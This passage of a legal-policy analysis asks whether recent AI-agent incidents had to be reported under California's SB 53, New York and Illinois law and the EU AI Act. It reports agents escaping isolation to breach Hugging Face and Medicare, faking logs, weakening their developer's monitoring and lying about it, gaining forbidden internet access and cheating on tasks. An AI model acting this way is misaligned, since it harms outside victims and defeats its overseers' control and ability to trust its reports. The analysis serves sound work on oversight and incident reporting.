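The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was meant to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better. The agents had also begun communicating without permission in May, during training, which is not an evaluation.

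The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and a court could decide either way on it. Arnold and Llerena think that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties described in the statute. OpenAI's August account, however, called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Having written this, OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a court that the risk had not materially increased. But the statute refers to catastrophic risk, and an agent's theft of test answers does not obviously show an increased risk that it will kill 50 people.

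There is also some doubt about whether SB 53 applied to the research model. According to proposed amendments to SB 53 that appear with LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, public data do not show whether the model's training passed 10^26 operations. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not settle the question.

State officials reached a firmer conclusion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI and METR published their findings 16 days later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office does not appear to have changed its position since.

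The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have required a report, because it covered losses of control that caused financial damage, and Hugging Face must have spent money containing and investigating the breach. The size of the research model would not have mattered under that draft.

The Medicare breach fits the final law less well than the monitoring cases do, because there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. An agent that weakens its developer's monitoring and lies about it resembles what the drafters had in mind, and the agents in the monitoring cases seem to have been doing ordinary work, not taking a test. However, the statute covers deception used "to subvert" controls, and the agent that lied did so afterwards. A lawyer could argue that it used deception to hide the subversion, not to carry it out. OpenAI has also suggested that the behaviour was benign, which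 would help the company deny any material increase in risk.

### A shorter deadline in New York and Illinois

New York's and Illinois's laws share California's definition of an incident, so they would have left the same doubts if they had been in force. They differ from California's law mainly in their deadlines. If the Hugging Face breach had qualified and OpenAI had recognised this on July 20, New York and Illinois would have required a report by July 23, and California by August 4. OpenAI's public statement came before both dates.

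A lower reporting threshold could have mattered much more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. If the laws had covered escapes that hurt nobody, OpenAI might have had to report one in early June. The report might not have prevented the breach, but somebody at the company would have had to investigate the escape and describe it to an outsider.

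### Was a hacked company's loss "harm to property"?

Four outcomes make an incident "serious" under the EU's AI Act. LawAI finds that only one of them, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly fit the Hugging Face breach. No deaths or illnesses were reported, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence suggests a serious enough violation of fundamental rights.

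Even the last outcome doesn't fit the incidents well, because "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents took data and credentials but broke no equipment. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report under the Act's wording.

The European Commission's guidelines lead to the opposite answer. They treat a "serious cybersecurity breach" related to a model as a serious incident, and their examples include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. LawAI argues that the second example shows a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach. This breach almost certainly counts as serious, since about 700 agents took part in the attack after getting past several layers of isolation.

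Neither document binds a court. But the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and has said it will follow its own guidelines, so a company that ignored them would take a considerable risk.

#### The research exemption

All of this assumes the Act applies to a model in testing. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by Küsters for the think tank cep, concludes that the breach likely falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

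LawAI's answer depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. The Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so Sol's part in the attack could bring the whole incident within the Act. OpenAI would then have to include the research model in its report, because a report that omitted the model that mainly caused the incident would hardly count as "relevant information". LawAI also notes that the Act requires providers to test their models against attack, which makes it odd to treat such testing as outside the law.

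This argument is reasonable, but the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if the research model had acted alone or a week earlier. A rule meant to warn regulators about the most capable models should not depend on whether a less capable model was also involved.

The other two disclosures are harder to classify. Public accounts do not establish whether the Medicare agent used a model that was on the EU market, and the monitoring cases involved no known breach of anyone else's systems.

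| Legal test | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: death or injury | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| California: deceived the developer outside a test for deception | Probably | No public evidence | Possibly, in one case |
| California: materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain | Uncertain, probably not | Uncertain |
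| California: report required | No, according to the state; legally uncertain | Probably not | Uncertain |
| New York and Illinois, had they been in force | Same doubts, with a 72-hour deadline | Same | Same |
| EU: wording of the Act | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| EU: Commission guidelines and code | Report, unless the research exemption applies | Uncertain | Uncertain, probably no report |

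### Did anyone file a report?

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and LawAI treats this as a report under the Act. But Constantin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the office found them insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. OpenAI may therefore have filed a serious-incident report or only shared information as a courtesy.

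In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

There is no public evidence that any of these events was reported to California under SB 53. The state keeps individual reports confidential, so one could exist, but Snow's statement makes that unlikely for the Hugging Face breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but those communications may not have included a report under a frontier AI law.

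At most, then, one of the known incidents led to a formal report under such a law, and even that one is uncertain.

### What the authorities did instead

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its ordinary power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the subpoenas went out on October 14, ran to more than 50 pages each, and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to know whether the companies' safety claims misled their customers, which it can investigate without a definition of loss of control.

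California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation of the hack. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

The European Commission has used the AI Act, but so far it has relied more on the wider duty to assess and reduce systemic risk than on the definition of a serious incident. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Commission's first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Anthropic's Claude model had also attacked three organisations during tests, and the Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches affected anyone in the EU.

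In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission can make that argument, it does not have to show that the hack damaged property, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption.

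Australia's prime minister said the Medicare breach had minor direct effects but called it "completely unacceptable". By November, the government was planning what Information Age called an AI crackdown. The frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU would not have guaranteed Australia a warning, because developers report incidents mainly to the authorities that administer those laws. The EU can share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if it has a suitable agreement with that country.

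### Does general law fill the gap?

In some respects, general law works better than the frontier laws. A report under SB 53 only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach was far more detailed than such a report has to be. But the FTC can demand internal documents and testimony, and Axios reported later in October that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

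Criminal law might also apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. LawAI thinks a case under the Act is arguable, though courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It wants Congress to ensure the law covers developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

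The weakness of general law is that an agency must know about an incident before it can investigate. The FTC's subpoenas came 12 weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Australia could not act on the Medicare breach for about three months because nobody had told it. Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide how much outsiders see. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days of activity from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

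General law also works best when there is an outside victim. Hugging Face could detect an intruder and call the police, and customers can complain about misleading claims. But nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed that an agent had weakened the company's internal monitoring. Consumer and hacking laws fit that event poorly, though it may be as useful a warning as a minor break-in. There is no obvious substitute for a reporting duty for internal failures like this.

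### The case for a high threshold

California's emergency office defended SB 53 by saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is fair, because agents often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI says most such cheating consists of simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website. If every shortcut required a report, the office might receive thousands of reports and overlook a serious one.

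High reporting thresholds also protect useful research, because a company that has to report every alarming test result may run fewer tests. LawAI finds a similar incentive in SB 53's rules on internal use, under which a developer that assesses less has less to send to the state. Companies that report more may also attract more criticism than rivals that stay silent.

These reasons justify excluding trivial events, but not requiring that somebody be injured. A break-in at another organisation is easy to distinguish from a shortcut on a test, even if it hurts no one. The burden is also small when a report needs only a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena suggest using wide categories for brief reports and narrow ones for demanding disclosures, and putting less urgent events in periodic reports. They also object that SB 53 requires a company to know whether an incident shows increased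 risk before reporting it, when the report is meant to help the government find that out.

LawAI's proposed amendments would replace most of these judgements with observable events. A developer would have to report when a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack or circumvents its developer's controls, or when someone steals unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would qualify, and the monitoring cases very probably would too.

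The category for circumventing controls might still cover too many incidents. A model that looks up an answer after its developer has told it to stay offline may have circumvented a control, and that seems to happen often. Legislators could limit the category to controls on security, monitoring and access to outside systems. They would also need to count a coordinated attack as one incident, so that an attack by 700 agents would not require 700 separate reports.

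The breach has already changed what rules some of the parties want. On August 3, Delangue called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI also called for stronger rules on August 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September 2026, Newsom revived SB 1047's idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In Executive Order N-9-26, he asked for a new definition of "critical safety incident" that would cover losses of control like the one at OpenAI.

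The resulting recommendations came out on November 18 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They propose wider incident reporting, state safety standards and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on them, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the new legislature on "full incident reporting".
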